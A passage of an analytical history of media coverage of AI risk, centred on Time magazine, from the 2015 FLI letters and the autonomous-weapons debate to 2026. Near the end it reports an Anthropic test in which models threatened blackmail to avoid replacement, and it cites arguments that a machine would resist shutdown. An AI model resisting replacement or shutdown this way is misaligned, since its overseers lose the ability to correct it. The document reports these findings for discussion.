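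On control, the agenda repeats Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence almost unchanged and cites him. It calls a system "corrigible" if it does not resist being switched off or given another task, and expresses the hope that researchers can design utility functions that produce such systems.

Russell and colleagues argued that spending money on AI safety research in 2015 was justified even if the chance of machines surpassing people at most mental tasks was "merely non-negligible", just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. They added that experts have a poor record of judging what is impossible. The physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

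Rutherford is a hand-picked example, and AI has its own long record of predictions that failed by being too optimistic. Both suggest that nobody can forecast the field well, and the argument needs only a probability that is not close to zero. The comparison with insurance is weaker, because a policyholder knows that the insurer will pay, whereas nobody knew whether early research would help with machines that did not yet exist. Funding that research was still a reasonable bet for modest sums, and one that doubters could accept. An AAAI panel in 2008 and 2009 was sceptical about an intelligence explosion but also recommended further research on the idea.

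### How the press reported it

On 12 January the technology site CNET ran Statt (2015), *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*. Nick Statt's first sentence was about a "sociopathic supercomputer" that could enslave mankind, though he put it decades away. He also wrote that the signatories were pledging to coordinate progress so that AI would not grow beyond humanity's control, but they had only recommended research. The Register took its headline from the letter's own words about AI doing what we want and put a joke about enslavement underneath.

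The headlines had some basis, since part of the agenda is about losing control of very capable machines and FLI described its purpose as reducing existential risks. But a reader of the CNET story would have expected a warning, and the letter reads more like the opening of a grant application.

A web search found no report by Time on the January letter. FLI published samples of the coverage in Galef (2015), *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, and in its January 2015 newsletter, and neither includes a Time report. FLI does not claim that either sample is complete, so Time may still have covered the letter.

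### Musk's gift and the first grants

On 15 January Musk gave FLI $10 million for a worldwide research programme. According to CSER (2015), most of the money was for technical work on AI and the rest was for fields such as economics, law and ethics. FLI quoted Musk's reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them. But he had been worried since at least the previous summer and sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, so the letter is very unlikely to have changed his mind, though it let him present the gift as support for the experts' view. He joked on Twitter that AI is all fun and games "until someone loses an I", and the car site Jalopnik headlined its story *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You* (2015).

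FLI announced the first grants on 1 July. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reported that FLI had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, contributed $1,186,000 of this, so a little under $6 million came from Musk. FLI kept the remaining $4 million or so of his gift for whichever areas turned out to be most promising.

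Many of the projects came directly from the agenda. Three teams, including groups at Berkeley and Oxford, would develop ways for AI systems to learn people's preferences by watching them. Dietterich would study how a learning system can notice that it is failing in a situation its designers never anticipated. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University would work on systems that explain their decisions to people, and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would work on keeping the interests of superintelligent systems in line with human values. The Oxford and Cambridge centres received £1 million between them, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). A year earlier, Bostrom had counted perhaps six people working full time on the control problem. The field was clearly growing, though his count is not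 directly comparable with the number of new projects, most of which addressed broader or more immediate problems.

A new *Terminator* film came out that week. Tegmark, FLI's president, said the danger of the Terminator scenario was not that it would happen but "that it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

### The July letter

Russell had the idea for the second letter, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015). FLI released it to the press on 27 July, and the organisers presented it the next day in Buenos Aires at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main meetings. Some sources therefore date it to 28 July.

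The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, reproduced the whole text. The signatories define autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". Their example is an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. They exclude cruise missiles, and remotely piloted drones if humans make all the targeting decisions. The definition therefore excluded the remotely piloted American drones then in the news.

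The signatories argued that such weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", and that if any major military power pushed ahead with them, the others would almost certainly follow. Unlike nuclear weapons, they would not require costly materials that are hard to obtain, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply. They would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", a reference to the Soviet rifle that spread around the world. Some would reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. The weapons would be well suited to assassinating people, subduing populations and killing members of a particular ethnic group. The signatories concluded that governments should prevent an arms race by banning "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

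They also argued that most AI researchers had no wish to build weapons and did not want a few colleagues to provoke a public backlash that would reduce AI's benefits to society. They cited as precedents the chemists and biologists who had supported the agreements against chemical and biological weapons, and the physicists who had supported the treaties banning space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers.

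The most persuasive part of the argument is that autonomous weapons would spread widely because they would be cheap to make, but this also makes a ban harder to enforce. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium because it is rare and difficult to make. A small drone with a camera is an ordinary product, and turning it into an autonomous weapon may be mostly a matter of software. Chemical weapons are the most useful of the precedents here, because states agreed to prohibit them even though many of their ingredients also have peaceful uses.

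The letter had about 1,300 signatures when the news agencies reported it. AP's *Say No to Skynet* (2015) gave the figures as 700 researchers and more than 600 other experts. About a week later the total had passed 17,000, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots eventually reported 20,171 signatories, including 2,981 AI or robotics researchers. The researchers' share fell from about half to 15% because members of the public also signed, but nearly 3,000 specialists was still a large number for the field. Hassabis was one of them.

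### Time's report and the scale of the coverage

Time covered the letter on the day FLI released it, in a time.com article by Nolan Feeney headlined "Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, Steve Wozniak Call for Ban on AI Weapons". No print version is known. The robotics site Robohub carried an extract under a different headline, *Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking join call for ban on artificially intelligent weapons* (Siegel, 2015). Feeney opened by writing that Hawking and Musk had joined "scores" of AI and robotics experts in calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons".

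That sentence is better than the headline because it puts the two men among the experts they had joined and keeps the letter's own term. "AI weapons" could also include a missile that uses AI to steer towards a target chosen by a person. "Scores" is too low for a letter with more than a thousand signatures. None of the three men in the headline was an AI researcher, though Wozniak was a computer engineer. The headline also left out Russell, who had the idea for the letter.

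Most outlets made the same choice. Fortune (2015) led with Musk, and ABC News ran Newcomb (2015), *Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Want to Save the World From Killer Robots*. Live Science wrote in its headline that Hawking and Musk had called for a ban on killer robots "before they take over", which confused the July letter, about weapons in human hands, with the fears of the previous year. TRANSCEND Media Service's *Musk, Wozniak and Hawking Urge Ban on Warfare AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), which reproduces the Guardian's report, shows that the Guardian illustrated it with a picture from the *Terminator* films, less than four weeks after Tegmark had complained about them.

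Robert Pattillo, an intern at Human Rights Watch, tried to list all the coverage of the letter. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015) reports that he counted 1,821 articles from 10 July to 25 August, including 594 in English and 326 in Spanish. The list is generous, since some items are only about a question-and-answer session that Hawking was holding on Reddit at the time, and many outlets ran versions of the same agency stories. Even if a large share of the articles is excluded, the letter received far more attention than its supporters could have expected from a conference announcement.

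### The dispute over a ban

The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published articles on both sides of the question, as did Defense One and The Conversation. According to AP, critics argued that robots on the battlefield could save lives. A machine can take a soldier's place in danger, and it does not fire out of panic or revenge. In the letter, the signatories had accepted that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce the owner's casualties, but pointed out that it would also make going to war easier. They thought AI could protect civilians in many ways without creating new tools for killing people.

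Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor who signed both letters, answered two practical objections to a ban in The Conversation. He responded to the objection that the technology already exists by pointing to lasers. Surgeons use them to correct eyesight, but no arms manufacturer has sold a blinding laser weapon since a United Nations protocol against such weapons came into force in 1998. He conceded that a ban would not stop terrorists, but said that they would have to develop the weapons themselves rather than buy them, and that armies could still use defensive technology against them.

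The second answer is only partly convincing, because Walsh also wrote that a few lines of code could turn a self-driving car into a weapon. If it is that easy, terrorists would have little need to buy autonomous weapons. A ban would do more to keep armies from ordering them by the million, and the signatories expected mass production to supply the black market. The laser precedent is also limited, because armies gave up only one narrow kind of weapon. Autonomy could improve almost any weapon they have, so they would be giving up much more.

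Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an essay from inside the campaign, added arguments missing from the letter. International law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to use proportionate force, and the essay questioned whether algorithms could do either. If a machine chose the wrong target, it would be unclear who was responsible. Opponents of a ban can reply that the machines will improve, and perhaps outperform frightened soldiers. That reply addresses the worry about accuracy but not the letter's argument about proliferation, because a warlord planning ethnic cleansing would want a weapon that reliably finds its intended targets.

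Both sides had more trouble with definitions. In January Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had asked whether autonomy could be defined precisely enough for a ban, whether states could enforce one, and what "meaningful human control" should mean. In July Russell and Tegmark signed a call for a ban that relied on that phrase without defining it. They were asking for the ban before they had answered their own questions, although the two positions are compatible, since diplomats often settle definitions while they negotiate a treaty. One of the grants FLI had announced on 1 July was for Heather Roff to study how to keep AI-driven weapons under meaningful human control.

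## The warnings and Time's coverage after 2015

In 2014 and 2015 Time reported the warnings in short items about what famous people had said. Over the following decade it published a call to shut down advanced AI, ran a cover about the end of humanity and built a team of AI reporters. Its writers had only predictions to report in 2014, but by the end of 2025 its AI reporters could describe how actual systems behaved.

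### Seven voices in 2016

Matt Peckham's 2016 print feature for Time, "Future-proofing", listed seven people under a scale from "AI will benefit humankind" to "AI will doom us all", with Ray Kurzweil first and Elon Musk last. Time also published a longer version at time.com that listed what seven of the "smartest people" thought about AI, and illustrated it with a Terminator robot.

Time kept Hawking, Bostrom and Musk from its December 2014 list, dropped Barrat and Vinge, and added Kurzweil, Bill Gates, the physicist Michio Kaku and Sam Altman, who ran the startup incubator Y Combinator. This selection was fairer than the first, because Time had chosen the five of 2014 for being worried. Gates was both hopeful and worried. He expected the simpler AI of the near future to be good for people if they managed it well, but thought that superintelligent systems would be "strong enough to be a concern"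 a few decades later. Thousands of AI researchers had signed FLI's letters by then, but Time still did not choose any of the leading ones, such as Russell or Hassabis.

The online list quoted Musk's remark about oversight with its qualifications, which earlier coverage had not done. But it again wrongly presented Bostrom's "Disneyland without children" as the world left after AI had disposed of humans.

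Kaku thought AI was a problem for the end of the century, and that if all else failed people could put "a chip in their brain to shut them off". Bostrom argued that a capable machine would have reason to prevent this. Peckham gave both men's opinions without pointing out that they conflict. He also didn't mention that Musk, who was at the gloomy end of the scale, had helped Altman found OpenAI in December 2015 and was helping to fund it. Altman's entry described OpenAI as a project to make AI available to everyone, which Altman thought should offset the risks.

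### Yudkowsky's essay and the extinction cover

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and early the next year Time made the competition among AI companies its cover story. In the accompanying newsletter, *The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything*, Chow and Perrigo told readers who were struggling to keep up with AI news that they felt the same way, even though they "cover it for a living."

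On 29 March 2023, time.com published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A week earlier, FLI had issued another open letter, asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Musk signed it, but Yudkowsky did not, because he thought it asked for far too little.

He argued that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He said that engineers did not know how to make a machine care about people, that a machine that did not care would use their atoms for something else, and that engineers could not learn from a failure that killed them. The systems of 2023 had come more than sixty years after the first work on AI, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe might easily take half that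 long.

Yudkowsky therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a system, lower the cap as algorithms improved, and track every advanced chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, he thought the states in the agreement should be willing to destroy it by air strike.

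A journalist raised the essay at a White House briefing within days. The proposed air strikes drew most of the criticism, some of it from people who shared Yudkowsky's fears but thought that bombing a nuclear power's data centre would itself risk catastrophe. Yet enforcement is the most consistent part of the proposal, because it gave Yudkowsky an answer to Vinge's objection that someone else would get there first. Musk had no such answer in 2014. It is unclear whether the great powers would ever agree to Yudkowsky's terms.

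The essay included steps of the argument that the 2014 list had left out, such as why a machine might kill people without hating them. Yudkowsky was also much more certain than Bostrom, or the experts Bostrom polled, had been. Near the end he wrote, "If we go ahead on this everyone will die." A reader can accept that every step is possible and still doubt that together they make this outcome nearly certain.

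Two months later Time put the subject on its cover with the words "The End of Humanity: How Real Is the Risk?" and the letters "a" and "i" glowing in "humanity". TheWrap's *Time Cover on AI Declaring ‘End of Humanity’ Slammed as Fake News* collected hostile replies from Twitter, including one that called the cover "not only widely inaccurate but dangerous". A few tweets are poor evidence of public opinion, and a question about the future can hardly be inaccurate, though the design was plainly meant to alarm.

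The print issue of 12 June 2023 carried more varied views than its cover suggested. Hendrycks (2023), in *Survival of the Fittest*, imagined a chief executive who gives an AI assistant small jobs such as drafting emails. The assistant becomes better at them than the staff, so the executive hands it the whole inbox, and then more. Dan Hendrycks argued that humanity was already on its way to giving up its dominance by such steps. His argument does not depend on an overnight intelligence explosion, so Geist's main objection to Bostrom does not apply to it. Bremmer (2023), in *The AI détente*, expected AI to become the most powerful engine of prosperity in history. The first danger he described was the threat to the accurate information on which democracy and free markets depend.

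Time published a third essay online on 31 May, by Katja Grace, who had written the reading guide to Bostrom's book. She disputed the idea of an arms race, which the magazine had put on its cover a few months before. Grace compared AI to people crossing thin ice, who could all reach their goal if they stepped carefully, rather than to a race that only the fastest runner wins. One of them reasons that sprinting may break the ice, but that Bob might sprint anyway and would be less careful. If AI is dangerous in this way, even a selfish person may do best to go slowly. The comparison works only if the people developing AI believe it is dangerous, and many in the industry did not.

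### Reporting from inside the industry

Time continued to publish warnings of extinction. *THE AI BAN WE NEED*, in the print issue of 24 November 2025, argued for a ban on superintelligence, which many experts expected within five years. It cited the recovery of the ozone layer as an example of the world acting together in time.

On 11 December Time named "the Architects of AI" its Person of the Year. The editor in chief, Sam Jacobs, wrote that there would be "no turning back or opting out", according to Axios' *AI architects are Time magazine's 2025 "Person of the Year"* (2025). The two issues are hard to reconcile, since a ban is a way of opting out. Arquitectura Viva's *TIME magazine names AI architects its Person of the Year* (2025) describes the two covers. One shows workers around giant letters spelling AI, and the other recreates a famous 1932 photograph of builders lunching on a girder,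 with eight industry leaders in their place, including Musk as the head of his company xAI.

Time's October 2014 item on Musk was short and second-hand. Campbell (2025) wrote *The Architects of AI Are TIME's 2025 Person of the Year* with Andrew Chow and Billy Perrigo, drawing on dozens of conversations across three continents with executives, computer scientists, economists, teenagers and grieving families. They explained how engineers train a language model to predict the next fragment of a word and then reward the responses they want. They also reported that Anthropic's engineers used its model Claude to help build the next version, and that Claude wrote up to 90% of its own code.

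They also wrote that researchers had found that AIs "can scheme, deceive, or blackmail". In one test that Anthropic described in 2025, models handling email for a fictional company learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair, and they often threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the test does not show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. But it did show a machine resisting replacement, which Bostrom had predicted by reasoning alone. Sceptics in 2014 had complained that nobody had seen this happen.

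Campbell and colleagues added that AI might eventually outcompete people, "as if an advanced species were on the cusp of colonizing the earth". The comparison resembles the alien landing in Hawking and Russell's column. This danger was a small part of the story, which was mostly about money, chips and politics. When Time explained why it chose the architects, it described risks including lost jobs, misinformation, cyberattacks and the concentration of power in a few business leaders.

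The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) said that people had moved on from the fears of 2023 and begun using AI to plan birthday parties. This impression, which was not based on a count of articles, was soon out of date. In another Time cover story, *The AI Tipping Point*, Perrigo (2026) reported on 15 September that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had drawn attention to AI safety, and described growing alarm inside the industry and the struggle to turn it into action. Time's warnings now came from people at the companies that built the systems, whereas in 2014 they had come from a physicist, a carmaker and several writers.

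Time's AI reporting staff had grown as well. In a memo of 31 August, Time (2026) announced that it had two new senior correspondents, in Washington and London, and that a third reporter was moving to San Francisco. They joined Perrigo and Chow, who already covered AI full time. The editors planned to expand their AI newsletter to five days a week, and reminded staff that Time had reported from inside Anthropic for a cover story in March and from inside OpenAI for one in August. An annual list of 100 people had also replaced the short lists of 2014 and 2016, and was now in its fourth edition, as Jacobs (2026) noted in *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI*.

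Reporting from inside companies requires their cooperation, and Time had financial links with some of them. Campbell and colleagues disclosed that OpenAI had a licensing agreement giving it access to Time's archive, and that Salesforce, whose chief executive Marc Benioff owns Time, had invested in Anthropic. In *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) alleged that the September cover concealed funding ties behind an "anti-AI panic". The ties that Time disclosed would, if anything, give it a motive to cover AI companies favorably, though a magazine can have links to both the industry and its critics.

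### Whether coverage changed minds

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, measured thirty years of AI coverage in The New York Times. No comparable count exists for Time. Horvitz had co-chaired the AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009.

Fast and Horvitz collected more than three million articles published from January 1986 to mid-2016 and extracted every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", over 8,000 in all. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated its relevance to AI and its level of optimism or pessimism, and marked which hopes and fears it expressed from a list that included the fear that humans would lose control of powerful AI. Fast and Horvitz then calculated, for each year, the share of AI articles in which at least one paragraph expressed a given fear.

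The share of New York Times articles on AI that expressed fear of losing control was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s. AI articles had also multiplied since 2009, so the number expressing this fear grew even more than the share did. Yet optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period, and hopes for AI in health care grew too.

The figures for fear are approximate. There were only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a few articles could change the share substantially. Fast and Horvitz also counted a fear if even one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. Requiring two votes removed these false positives but missed 41% of the real cases. If the workers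 made such errors at a similar rate throughout the period, the errors would make a trend harder to see but would not necessarily create one.

Coverage of AI began rising steeply in late 2009, almost five years before *Superintelligence*, and one of the articles that Fast and Horvitz quote on losing control dates from that year. The 2014 warnings from Musk and Hawking therefore did not start the trend, though they may have strengthened it.

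To see whether the pattern extended beyond one newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained a classifier on their labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015. Fear of losing control followed a similar course on Reddit. Reddit users may have picked up the fear from newspapers, reporters may have picked it up from the internet, or both may have been reacting to Musk and to better technology.

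*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments in which 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, so such coverage can change opinion. They did not make participants less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more in any case. But reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from reading Time for ten years, and nobody has shown how much real coverage changed public opinion or how long any effect lasted.

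In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) made a popular criticism, arguing that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. The experiments are evidence against this as a claim about what ordinary readers worry about, but they did not test whether talk of doom distracts legislators, who have less time and are easier for executives to reach.

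### The warnings in December 2026

Hawking had warned in 2014 that full AI would take off on its own and redesign itself ever faster. By 2026 AI was doing a substantial part of the work of improving AI. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. This is a serious problem for Geist's case against self-improvement. But Claude was working under human supervision, and the change took months. Hawking was right that AI would help redesign itself, though it does not yet do so on its own.

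Musk's call for oversight has a more complicated history, because he went on to build what he had warned about. He left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023, the month he signed FLI's letter asking for a pause, he set up xAI to compete with OpenAI. In January 2026 he posted that "2026 is the year of Singularity", as Fair Observer reported. Critics such as Lennard see self-interest in executives who warn of catastrophe while selling the product. Musk said in 2023 that he would pause AI if he could, but that since a pause seemed unrealistic he preferred to build a safer version himself. His defenders can add that he was worried long before he had an AI company to promote. Musk's defence is sincere enough to take seriously, but it follows the same reasoning as the runner in Grace's ice analogy, who trusts himself to sprint more carefully than Bob.

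Musk had leaned towards oversight of AI in 2014, and by late 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed it in detail. Amodei called in September 2026 for a slowdown at the frontier of AI, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis backed the call, according to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios report from December. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let governments block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei opposed a general pause, so his plan falls well short of what Yudkowsky had asked for in Time. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The charge is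 plausible for any rule that large firms can afford to follow and small ones cannot, but such a rule could still reduce the danger.

The ban on autonomous weapons had made the least progress. Diplomats discuss it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also produced the ban on blinding lasers that Toby Walsh had cited in 2015. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed to start them at a review conference in Geneva in November.

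The UN talks on AI weapons failed to produce legal rules. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and that the conference decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain open. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report of 21 November, gave 2028 as the new target. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement. Max Tegmark, whose institute had issued the 2015 letter, complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities".

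Activists cited by ABC News said that armies in a few conflicts had already used drones that strike targets independently. The mass production that the letter's signatories feared had not followed, so diplomats still had some time to agree on a ban before the weapons became common.
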